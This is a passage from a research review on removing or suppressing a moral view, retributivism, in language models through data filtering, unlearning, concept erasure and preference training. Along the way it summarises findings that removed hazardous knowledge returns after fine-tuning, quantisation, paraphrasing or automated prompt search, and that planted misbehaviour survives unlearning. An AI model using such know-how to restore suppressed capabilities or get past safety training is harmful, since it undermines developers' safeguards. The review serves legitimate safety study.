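O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models used information supplied in a prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to use them. That suits a developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge unless trusted users supply it, but it makes filtering less useful against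 a moral view that a user can state in a sentence. The researchers could block the use of supplied information by adding circuit breaking, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood further training and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong details, then mixed these versions into midtraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject. A developer who replaced defences of retributivism with caricatures might likewise teach the model that the view exists and roughly what it concerns.

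### Toxic text and the case for keeping it

Filtering for toxicity has a longer and less encouraging record. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents automatically from 0 to 1 and removed those above a threshold. The mildest threshold, 0.95, removed about 2% of one large web collection, and the strictest, 0.3, removed 39%. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

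The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of the recognition task. The inverse filter produced the best recognition on every dataset. Recognising a moral view is the least demanding of the abilities involved in representing it. If filtering out retributivism had a similar effect, the model might miss retributivist assumptions when a user asked it to analyse a judge's ruling.

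Li and colleagues took up the question two years later and asked what happens after post-training. They suspected that in a model which rarely sees toxic text, the direction for toxicity overlaps more with those of unrelated features. They first tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions in which to represent twelve features, each a short repeating sequence. With N features in M dimensions, at least one feature's overlap, which they call entanglement, can be no lower than

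√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)),

or 0.43 in this case. In practice the features averaged about 0.8. The researchers then varied how often some of the sequences appeared in training. Rare sequences were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as they became more common.

Li and colleagues next trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of clean web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They did not measure entanglement in these models, so the toy result supports the explanation only by analogy. They trained a probe on each attention head, and the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one, a small but statistically clear difference. The 25% model also had more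 heads where the probe was especially accurate, which are the heads that steering uses.

Steering had much larger effects. The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, for the clean model and the one trained on data with 10% 4chan text. It also shows prediction error, a rough measure of fluency, and lower is better for both.

| Steering | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: prediction error | 10% model: toxicity | 10% model: prediction error |
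|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The 10% model's advantage under weak steering came with almost no loss of fluency. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity but seriously reduced its fluency. At an error of 3.23, the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had given before.

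Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic training data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment, and their results don't show how much retributivist writing a model should be trained on.

Developers usually shape a model's values with preference training instead of steering, so Li and colleagues' results for direct preference optimisation matter more here. With that method, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 10% model 27.5. The lowest score was 26.9, at 15%, and by 20% it had risen to 29.3. Fine-tuning on example answers did much less, bringing the clean model to 39.3 and the 10% model to 37.6. Exposure helped under every method, but by very different amounts. It also gave some protection against adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the clean model gave harmful answers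 to these prompts 46% of the time and the 10% model 38.5% of the time.

These findings favour letting a model learn retributivism before training it to prefer rehabilitation. However, they come from small models and concern toxicity, which an automatic scorer can detect in a single sentence and a model can avoid by changing its wording. To stop acting on retributivism, a model has to change which considerations affect its recommendations, and nobody has shown that earlier exposure to the view makes that easier.

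### Knowledge, propensities and desert

Filtering worked for biology and medicine but backfired in some ways for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues conjectured that filtering prevents a model from acquiring precise knowledge but not propensities. They tested this in a small experiment on two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained, one of them on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests, and considerably easier to prompt into answering them with a series of examples. This fits the conjecture, but O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending a result from such small models to large ones.

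The hypothesis assumes that the knowledge a filter can stop is precise and comes from few documents. Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests that the number of documents may matter less. Medicine comes up in news reports, advice columns and biographies, yet they could still filter it effectively, perhaps because medical writing has a distinctive vocabulary. They also attribute the difference between medicine and toxicity to vocabulary. Toxic writing consists largely of words that also appear in harmless contexts, so clean training text contains the words but not their toxic use. Most writing about desert also consists largely of words that appear in other contexts.

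Filtering out discussion of AI reduced a propensity, which counts against a strict reading of the hypothesis. But Tice and colleagues found that filtering added little once the training text included stories about well-behaved AI systems.

Some parts of retributivism would be easier to filter out of training data than others. Herbert Morris's argument about fair burdens is precise and appears in a limited body of philosophy and legal theory, so a good filter could probably keep it from a model. The three principles that define the view are more widespread, but they have recognisable formulations. The thought that a cruel man got off lightly has no fixed wording or typical source, so removing philosophy journals would remove few instances of it. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic writing from a training mix, their model's score on academic questions rose by 2.2 points relative to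 the full mix, while removing a general web crawl lowered it by 5.9. The crawl was about twice as large, which could explain some of the difference, but the researchers also suspect that general web text and books cover most academic topics. If so, they are even more likely to cover everyday ideas about punishment.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models learn moral concerns from ordinary text. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five broad groups, including care and fairness. For each group, the researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated moral sentences from sentences about mere social norms, and measured how far apart the two sets lay along it relative to their spread. All five groups had their own directions after pretraining alone, and post-training altered this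 structure. The researchers removed no text, and fairness is much broader than desert. But if next-word prediction on general web text is enough to produce such directions, a developer would have to remove a great deal of that text to prevent them.

Filtering would therefore probably most affect the parts of retributivism that the developer has least reason to fear. The model would lose the theory's best arguments and its limits on punishment, but could keep the everyday disposition to demand suffering for wrongdoers. A defender of filtering could reply that a disposition without a theory behind it might be easier to train away later, but Li and colleagues' results on toxicity suggest otherwise.

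### The experiment that is missing

A limited search of preprints found no experiment in which researchers filtered a moral or political outlook from pretraining text and tested the resulting model. The nearest evidence is observational. Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about sensitive political topics in the languages of countries with contrasting political attitudes. The answers differed by language, which they attribute to the training text. The differences persisted in GPT-4, though it was more liberal overall. They recommend selecting training data carefully, even if that means using less of it, because in their view filtering a model's responses afterwards adds new biases without removing the old ones. Their results make it plausible that leaving out one side's writing would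 shift a model's politics, but can't show that the model would also lose the ability to explain that side.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, human annotators judged whether particular sentences should stay in the training data. One objected that a removal would mean the "loss of some political points of view". The paper infers that models trained without such viewpoints could no longer represent them and would spread particular political leanings. It did not test this on a model trained on the filtered text.

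Political filtering may spread beyond the developer who chose it. *Position* points out that someone who filters or manipulates public datasets can influence other models trained on them without those models' developers knowing. A developer who published a corpus with retributivism removed could therefore affect how other developers' models treat punishment, even if those developers had never considered the question.

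A direct test would compare three models: one trained on all the text, one trained without retributivist writing, and one trained without an equally large random sample. The random sample matters because Longpre and colleagues could not rule out that their filtered models answered general questions worse only because they were trained on less text. Testers would ask each model to state the retributivist view, to predict a retributivist's verdict on the burglar facing twenty years, and to give its own recommended sentences for two thieves who differ only in what they deserve. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should impair the first two answers and leave the recommendations mostly unchanged. If only the model trained without retributivist writing gave both thieves the same sentence, filtering would have changed the model's own disposition, and the case for removal would be considerably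 stronger.

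## Deleting a view after training: unlearning and concept erasure

Filtering can't help a developer who decides after pretraining to remove retributivism, because the model has already learned from the essays, court judgments and crime novels that express it. Starting again without that text would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. Unlearning and concept erasure are cheaper ways to remove something from a finished model. Unlearning trains the model further, while concept erasure edits its activations and can leave its parameters unchanged.

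### Matching a model that never saw the text

The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the text that the developer wants it to forget. Training involves chance, so the same text can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if training on all the text and then unlearning the unwanted part produces each possible model with the same probability as training without that part. This is rarely possible with large models, so most researchers accept approximate unlearning, in which the two probability distributions may differ within some tolerance.

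One common way to set the tolerance uses two numbers, ε and δ. If X is an outcome from the unlearned model and Y an outcome from the retrained one, then for every set S of outcomes

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ,

and the same must hold with X and Y exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if the retrained model recommended prison for a burglar 20% of the time, the unlearned model would have to do so between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time.

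Among the developer's three models, the retrained model is the filtered model, so perfect unlearning would make the unlearned model indistinguishable from it, including in its weaknesses. If the filtered model still favoured harsh sentences because of the crime novels in its training data, the unlearned model should too. Yoon and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. They think that if a retrained model still gives a "forgotten" answer because the same information appears elsewhere in its data, a correctly unlearned model should also give it.

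They complain that many researchers use the word "unlearning" for something weaker, such as teaching a model to reply "I don't know", to give certain phrases a lower probability, or to replace one fact with another. These changes can be useful, but they don't make the model resemble one that never saw the text. The usual tests don't detect the difference. They count a failure to give the reference answer as forgetting, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

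The difference matters for moral views because a model can learn more from a text than how to repeat it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to maths problems. It might stop reproducing the solutions but still be better at maths because it learned from them. Similarly, a model might fail every question about Kant and still recommend a longer sentence for the spiteful thief than for the pressured one. Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers planted training examples that made models misbehave, then tried to make the models unlearn them. The misbehaviour often survived, even though the researchers knew exactly which examples to delete.

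One objection to the strict definition is that retraining a very large model just to check an unlearned one is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before training on the unwanted text, provided they say so. A saved copy would not help with retributivism, because it appears in ordinary text from the start of pretraining. A smaller retrained model would be feasible, but the developer would first need a filter that could find text expressing the view.

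### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is a widely used method for removing hazardous knowledge. It needs a collection of texts to forget and another to keep. For retributivism, these might be retributivist essays and unrelated encyclopedia articles. The developer chooses a layer of the model and a random direction u, then trains the model to minimise a loss that Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write as

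L = E‖h<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>F</sub>) − cu‖² + α E‖h<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>R</sub>) − h<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>R</sub>)‖².

x<sub>F</sub> is a text to forget, x<sub>R</sub> is a text to keep, and E is an average over texts of each kind. The function h gives the layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of a text, either in the model under training ("new") or in a frozen copy of the original ("old"). The first term is small when every retributivist essay produces roughly the same meaningless vector cu. The second is small when encyclopedia articles produce the same activations as before. The number c sets the length of the meaningless vector, and α sets the weight given to preserving the rest.

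After successful training, the later layers receive almost no information about a retributivist passage. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that this makes the model's scores for the next token more random, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence. A filtered model would instead probably give a fluent wrong answer if asked what retributivists believe, perhaps that they believe in revenge. This is why Yoon and colleagues classify methods like RMU as obfuscation.

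How well RMU works also depends on the choice of layer. In middle and later layers, the original activations can be longer than cu, and training then fails to bring them to the target. Dang and colleagues' improved version sets c in proportion to the length of the original activations, which makes the method work at most layers.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested a closely related method called CUT on hazardous biology and computer security. CUT replaces the random direction with the difference between a model's activations on "You are a novice at" a subject and on "You are an expert at" the same subject. In a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes on the model's activations did little better than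 guessing, which is some evidence that CUT did more than suppress answers in the model's output.

The damage was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. The model kept most of its college biology and computer science, but lost introductory virology and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected texts on specific subjects for the model to retain, but CUT worked better with general encyclopedia text, because texts too close to the unwanted material could teach it to the model again. This is a serious problem for deleting a moral view such as retributivism, because the ideas that most need protection, like proportionate sentencing and the ban on punishing the innocent, appear in the texts that resemble retributivist essays. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such damage more generally to the way RMU-type methods disturb activations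 without regard to individual features, although models encode different kinds of knowledge in overlapping parts of the same space.

CUT would also have difficulty removing a moral view because it pushes the model towards answering like a novice. An expert in retributivism is more competent than a novice, but a novice can hold the view just as firmly. After CUT, the model might still recommend retributive punishments, but with worse arguments.

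### Erasing a direction

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, take a more exact approach. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, edits activations so that no linear classifier can read a chosen concept from them. To use it on retributivism, a developer would record the activations x for many passages and label each passage as retributivist or rehabilitative. LEACE then replaces each x with

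r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation vector. Subtracting μ centres the data. The matrix W then whitens it, which means rescaling it so that its variance is 1 in every direction and its dimensions are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part of the result that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ returns that part to the original scale. Finally, LEACE subtracts it from x. With two labels, the deleted part has at most one dimension. Belrose and colleagues prove that no edit of this general form (a linear map plus a constant) achieves the same guarantee with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

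The guarantee follows from a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if both groups of passages have the same average activations. When the averages are equal, the classifier gives both groups the same average score, because its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation vector. For the usual convex measures of error, the average error over a group is never lower than the error at that average score. The classifier therefore can't do better than giving every passage that same score.

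As a two-dimensional example of the edit, suppose the activations are already centred and whitened, with equal numbers of passages for each view. The retributivist passages average (0.6, 0) and the rehabilitative ones (−0.6, 0), so the averages differ only along the first axis. LEACE deletes that axis, turning every point (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). Both averages become (0, 0), and no linear classifier can separate the groups better than a constant guess.

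Now suppose that the model encodes how fair a sentence is along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2). Erasure turns this direction into (0, 1/√2), which halves its squared length from 1 to ½. This loss can change the model's judgements. Suppose sentence A lies at (0.8, 0.2) and sentence B at (−0.2, 0.4). Before erasure, A scores 0.71 for fairness and B scores 0.14. Afterwards, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.28, so their order has reversed.

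A direction at an angle θ to the erased axis keeps sin²θ of its squared length. A concept at right angles to retributivism would be unaffected, while one at 60 degrees would keep three quarters of its squared length. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so most unrelated concepts probably lie close to a right angle. Related moral concepts are less likely to, because Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan found that moral frameworks share features. The erasure method minimises the total change to the activations, but even a small total change can fall mostly on fairness.

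Belrose and colleagues' experiments show that the damage from erasing a concept depends on what the model uses it for. When they erased the distinction between parts of speech at every layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. A model uses grammar far more often than retributivism, so erasing retributivism would probably do much less damage, unless the edit also removed the broader idea of desert.

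### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the edit. Suppose that after erasure every rehabilitative passage lies at 0 on the second axis, while half the retributivist passages lie at 1 and the other half at −1. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that squares the coordinate can separate them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they might recover the view in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without also destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

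Linear information can also remain within subgroups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable when the erased concept is associated with another that the developer wants to keep readable. Suppose 60% of retributivist passages concern murder and the rest concern burglary, while only 20% of rehabilitative passages concern murder. Let m and b be the average activations for murder and burglary. If the two views had identical averages within each crime, making their overall averages equal would require

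0.6m + 0.4b = 0.2m + 0.8b,

which is possible only if m = b. The activations would then contain no linear information about which crime a passage concerned. The developer must either lose that information or leave retributivism linearly readable in passages about at least one of the crimes.

He, Li and colleagues tested LEACE on image models rather than language models. The erased attribute remained readable within subgroups in all four models they tested on photographs of faces. They propose a version that erases the concept separately within each subgroup, and on chest X-rays it recovered most of the useful information that ordinary LEACE had removed. A developer could use it to erase retributivism while protecting the distinction between murder and burglary. But the method protects only one distinction at a time and needs labels for it, and a moral view is associated with many distinctions.

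### Attempts on bias and toxicity

Researchers have also tried to delete concepts that are closer to a moral view than hazardous biology is. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, on short biographies. They then measured how well a classifier predicted each person's profession and how much its success rate differed between women and men. Erasure cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. He, Li and colleagues' theorem suggests a possible reason: gender and profession are associated, so information about gender may have remained within each profession. The experiment measured unequal treatment by a separate classifier, not the attitudes expressed in a model's own writing.

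Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to make models unlearn a tendency to write toxic text. The kind of loss designed for unlearning hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained linear probes at nine layers to find the direction for toxicity at each one, and trained the model to make its activations on toxic text perpendicular to those directions. This reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a limited drop in general knowledge. They needed several layers because the direction for toxicity changed considerably across the network.

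These results suggest that a method that deletes facts may do little to change a disposition. Even the better method left most of the toxicity in place, and retributivism would be harder to label than toxicity. Atil and colleagues measured toxicity with an automatic classifier, so their results don't show whether the models became worse at understanding abusive language.

Another approach is to edit the model's parameters. The developer trains a copy of the model on unwanted text, calculates how each parameter changed, and subtracts that change from the original model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, report that researchers have used this method, called task-vector negation, to suppress toxic and biased writing. They warn that simply subtracting one ability can damage a similar one, and describe refinements that estimate what the two share and preserve it. Retributivism might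 share most of what makes it attractive with ordinary ideas of fairness, so protecting the shared part might leave little to subtract.

### How deleted material returns

Unlearned models can resist clever prompts fairly well. Li, Pan and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make a 34-billion-parameter model reveal hazardous information. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but after CUT the model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, they tried only one question from each subject. Yoon and colleagues cite studies of various unlearning methods in which paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language was often enough to recover supposedly forgotten content.

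Changes to the model itself are a bigger threat. Yoon and colleagues review studies reporting that a small amount of further training can bring deleted material back, and so can quantisation, which stores the parameters with less precision to save memory. Quantisation adds no information, so the deleted material must still have been in the parameters. Atil and colleagues also cite evidence that much of the information may remain there after unlearning. The further training need not concern the deleted subject, since O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking, which resembles RMU, by training on encyclopedia articles.

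A company that deleted retributivism and later trained the model on tax law might therefore restore the view by accident. It would probably not notice unless it repeated its tests after every update. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests of a single model do not establish that a removal will survive later updates. They also point out that many AI systems now search documents and keep memories of past conversations. Such a system could look up retributivism even if the view had been deleted from its parameters.

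Quick relearning does not by itself prove that the deletion failed. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the unlearned model's recovery with how quickly a model retrained without the deleted material learns it. The retrained model might also pick up retributivism quickly, because it would have learned about desert from prizes and wages. If both models learned retributivism after training on the same few essays, the unlearning might have worked but been of little use.

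### Deciding what to forget

A developer who wants a model to forget a novel can supply the novel, but forgetting a person is harder. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King would mean forgetting the facts of his life, the contents of his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the films based on them. The developer can at least begin with texts that mention his name. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) count biases and capabilities among the abstract things that researchers try to delete, usually by collecting sample texts about the target and unlearning those. Deleting an abstract target is much harder than deleting given texts, they explain, because the target is connected with other things that the model should keep.

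People can rely on a moral view without naming it, and no list of facts covers it completely. Any collection of retributivist texts would therefore be a sample, and the developer would have to hope it was representative. Philosophy papers alone would miss the everyday forms of the view, just as they would for a filter. Adding crime novels would capture more of these forms, but also a lot of plot, dialogue and ordinary moral feeling. Qiu and colleagues note that texts chosen for unlearning typically contain many words irrelevant to the target, and that simple methods often damage a model's general ability as a result.

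A good critic of retributivism states the view accurately before attacking it. Training the model to forget such critics' texts may remove the reasons for rejecting retributivism, but training it to retain them preserves a clear statement of the view that the developer is trying to delete. This problem doesn't arise when the developer wants the model to forget a book, because a hostile review rarely contains the whole book.

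It is also unclear how to measure success. A tester can check whether a model still recites a novel or gives a person's address. But if a developer tries to remove the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment and then asks the model to sentence a burglar, there is no correct answer to compare with its reply, because even people who had never thought of that idea could recommend prison for other reasons. The developer could only find out what the reply should have been by retraining the model without the idea.

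The developer could avoid some of these problems by writing pairs of replies to the same sentencing case, identical except that one appeals to what the offender deserves. Training the model to make that reply less likely would target the use of desert more precisely than any collection of essays. Lizzo and Heck describe an unlearning method of roughly this kind, negative preference optimisation, which adapts preference training to make the model favour unwanted replies less. But the pairs specify how the model should answer rather than what it should no longer know, so a developer who used them would be doing something very close to shaping.

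## Training preferences after the model has learned the view

Preference training can make a model much less likely to offer a retributivist's reply about a burglar as its own advice, while leaving it able to write that reply. The usual methods try to raise the score of the model's answers while keeping the model close to what it was before this training. The balance between these two aims determines how much less likely the rival reply becomes and how easily later training can bring it back.

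### How the probabilities change

Let π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x before preference training, π(y|x) the same probability afterwards, and r(x, y) the reward, or score, for the reply. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used method, has an objective that Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write as a loss to minimise. Turned round, it is the quantity to maximise:

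E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>).

E is an average over prompts and the model's own replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over those replies. It is zero when training has changed nothing and grows as π diverges from π<sub>ref</sub>. The number β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

The best possible solution is

π*(y|x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

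where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Training cannot affect the first term, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose that when a model is asked about the burglar, 30% of its replies recommend prison because he deserves it, and the other 70% recommend treatment. The retributivist replies get a reward 2 points lower, and β is 0.5. The ratio of retributivist to rehabilitative replies starts at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies it by exp(−2/0.5), about 0.018, which gives 0.0078, so the retributivist share falls to about 0.8%. If a later developer trains this model with an equal and opposite reward gap, that training multiplies the ratio by exp(4), about 55, and the share returns to exactly 30%.

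Now suppose that filtering has reduced the starting rate of retributivist replies to one in a billion. The same favourable push raises them to only about 55 in a billion. Reaching 30% would take a reward gap of about 10. Even that might fail in practice, because PPO scores replies that the model itself produces, and a reply this rare would almost never appear. The later developer would first have to teach the model the view from examples.

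Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward function. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which a judge prefers reply y<sub>w</sub> to reply y<sub>l</sub> with probability σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub>), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss is

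L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y<sub>w</sub>|x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x)) − β log(π(y<sub>l</sub>|x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x)))].

Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Once the retributivist share has fallen from 30% to 0.8%, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (0.35 + 3.65) = 2. This matches the reward gap of 2, at which judges prefer the rehabilitative reply in 88% of comparisons, and the loss is 0.13.

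Real training can depart from this ideal. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how DPO can suppress both replies too much and proposes a constraint to prevent it. In the formula, a larger β also keeps the model closer to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues observed this with PPO but found the reverse with DPO. One possible reason is that β also scales the updates in DPO, so with a small β their training may have ended well short of the optimum.

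Even if the formula held exactly, the 0.8% would measure only how often the model gives retributivist advice when asked about a criminal sentence. It would not measure whether the model represents retributivism, since asking it to define the view or predict its verdicts takes different prompts. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what training has done to the representation.

### What training leaves inside the model

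Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxicity in GPT-2 medium, which was already a small and old model. They concentrated on its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. Each neuron in an MLP compares the activations x with a key vector k<sub>i</sub> and adds a value vector v<sub>i</sub> to them, so that the MLP's output is

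Σ m<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, with m<sub>i</sub> = f(k<sub>i</sub> · x),

where f is a fixed function that is large only when its input is positive. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe for toxicity and picked out the 128 value vectors closest to its direction. Many of these made insults and swear words more likely.

Lee and colleagues then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts known to provoke abuse, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Every set of parameters still pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean no change of direction), and the toxic value vectors were intact. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less often. The researchers confirmed this by making the key vectors of seven toxic neurons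 ten times longer, which brought toxicity back to 0.458. They suspect the changes were so small and widely spread because DPO penalizes divergence from the original model.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Lee co-wrote, found this explanation incomplete. It studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models of up to 8 billion parameters. Setting the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. About half of these neurons pushed the activations away from toxicity and the others pushed towards it, but the net effect was a reduction. DPO had again barely changed the parameters.

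The later work therefore supports the claim that DPO leaves the unwanted mechanism in place, but not the claim that a few neurons control it. If retributivism behaved similarly, the developer could expect the view to survive training but could not count on finding it in a few neurons. The analogy is loose, because a single neuron can promote a swear word but probably not a whole argument.

Other preference methods change the model differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, then trained linear probes to tell the activations for preferred answers from those for rejected ones. PPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, left the probes about as accurate as before. DPO and ORPO made the two kinds of answer harder to separate in the Llama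 and Qwen models but not in the third. ORPO also lowered the Llama model's score on a test of general performance from 6.33 to 2.12 out of ten, so the loss of information there may be part of wider damage.

These probes detect whether an answer was the preferred one, which is quite different from detecting whether it rests on a moral view. Sinha and colleagues also stress that they did not test which components cause the behaviour. Still, their results give a developer who wants to keep retributivism represented a reason to check for it with a probe after training, and to prefer a method that changes the activations less.

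A developer could also use the same pairs for removal. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes REPO, which takes preferred and rejected continuations as DPO does, but trains the model until a classifier can no longer use the activations at each token to distinguish the two. The paper classes REPO as unlearning and contrasts it with earlier preference methods, which do not erase knowledge of the rejected text. Whether the developer is shaping the model or deleting something from it therefore depends on the loss used with the sentencing pairs.

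### Learning a view or learning a style

Preference training can also fail by changing the model's manner but not its advice. The evidence closest to moral views comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who tracked models' positions on topics such as abortion and immigration. They put 550 questions on eleven topics to Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supportive, opposed or neutral.

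Fine-tuning on example answers largely set the models' positions, often early in that stage. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed those positions much less, though a few shifts were noticeable. Training with SimPO, for example, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data, because the better and worse answers in a typical pair take much the same position and differ mainly in length, tone or wording.

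To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, PPO still hardly moved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the pairs favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the pairs favoured opposition, which was rare at the start, DPO increased it but did not make it the model's main position. This agrees with the formula, in which the starting probability limits what a given reward can achieve. It also gives some support to the finding by Li and colleagues that DPO reduced toxicity more in models that had seen some toxic text, since both results suggest that preference training works best on what a model has already learned.

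Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked at which features preference training uses. They trained a small add-on to adjust interpretable features of a model's activations to satisfy a preference objective. The add-on relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, and less on features for concepts such as honesty. If a developer paired polished arguments for rehabilitation with crude demands for revenge, the model might likewise learn to write politely and still recommend twenty years for the burglar. The two replies in a pair should match in length, tone and quality, and differ in whether desert counts as a reason.

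Training may also work on the questions it covers but fail on others. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI argue that safety training redirects stereotypes without removing them. They gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. Some prompts openly asked the model to choose between social groups, and others had it fill in a blank or continue a story. In one example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a member of a caste long treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee, but picks "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a person who was "pure and sacred".

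Kumar and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their title makes. According to their abstract, models counter stereotypes when the question is open and reproduce them when it is indirect. But the largest gap they highlight is in the opposite direction. When GPT-5.4-mini answered open questions about who should get a position, it always chose the stereotyped option, compared with 57% of the time in sentence completions. That score excludes the 23% of open questions it refused. Kumar and colleagues did not examine any model's activations or compare models before and after safety training, so they cannot show that training redirected bias. Sun and colleagues did compare models before and after training, for racial associations, and their results are better evidence that training can suppress the open form of a bias while the indirect form persists or grows.

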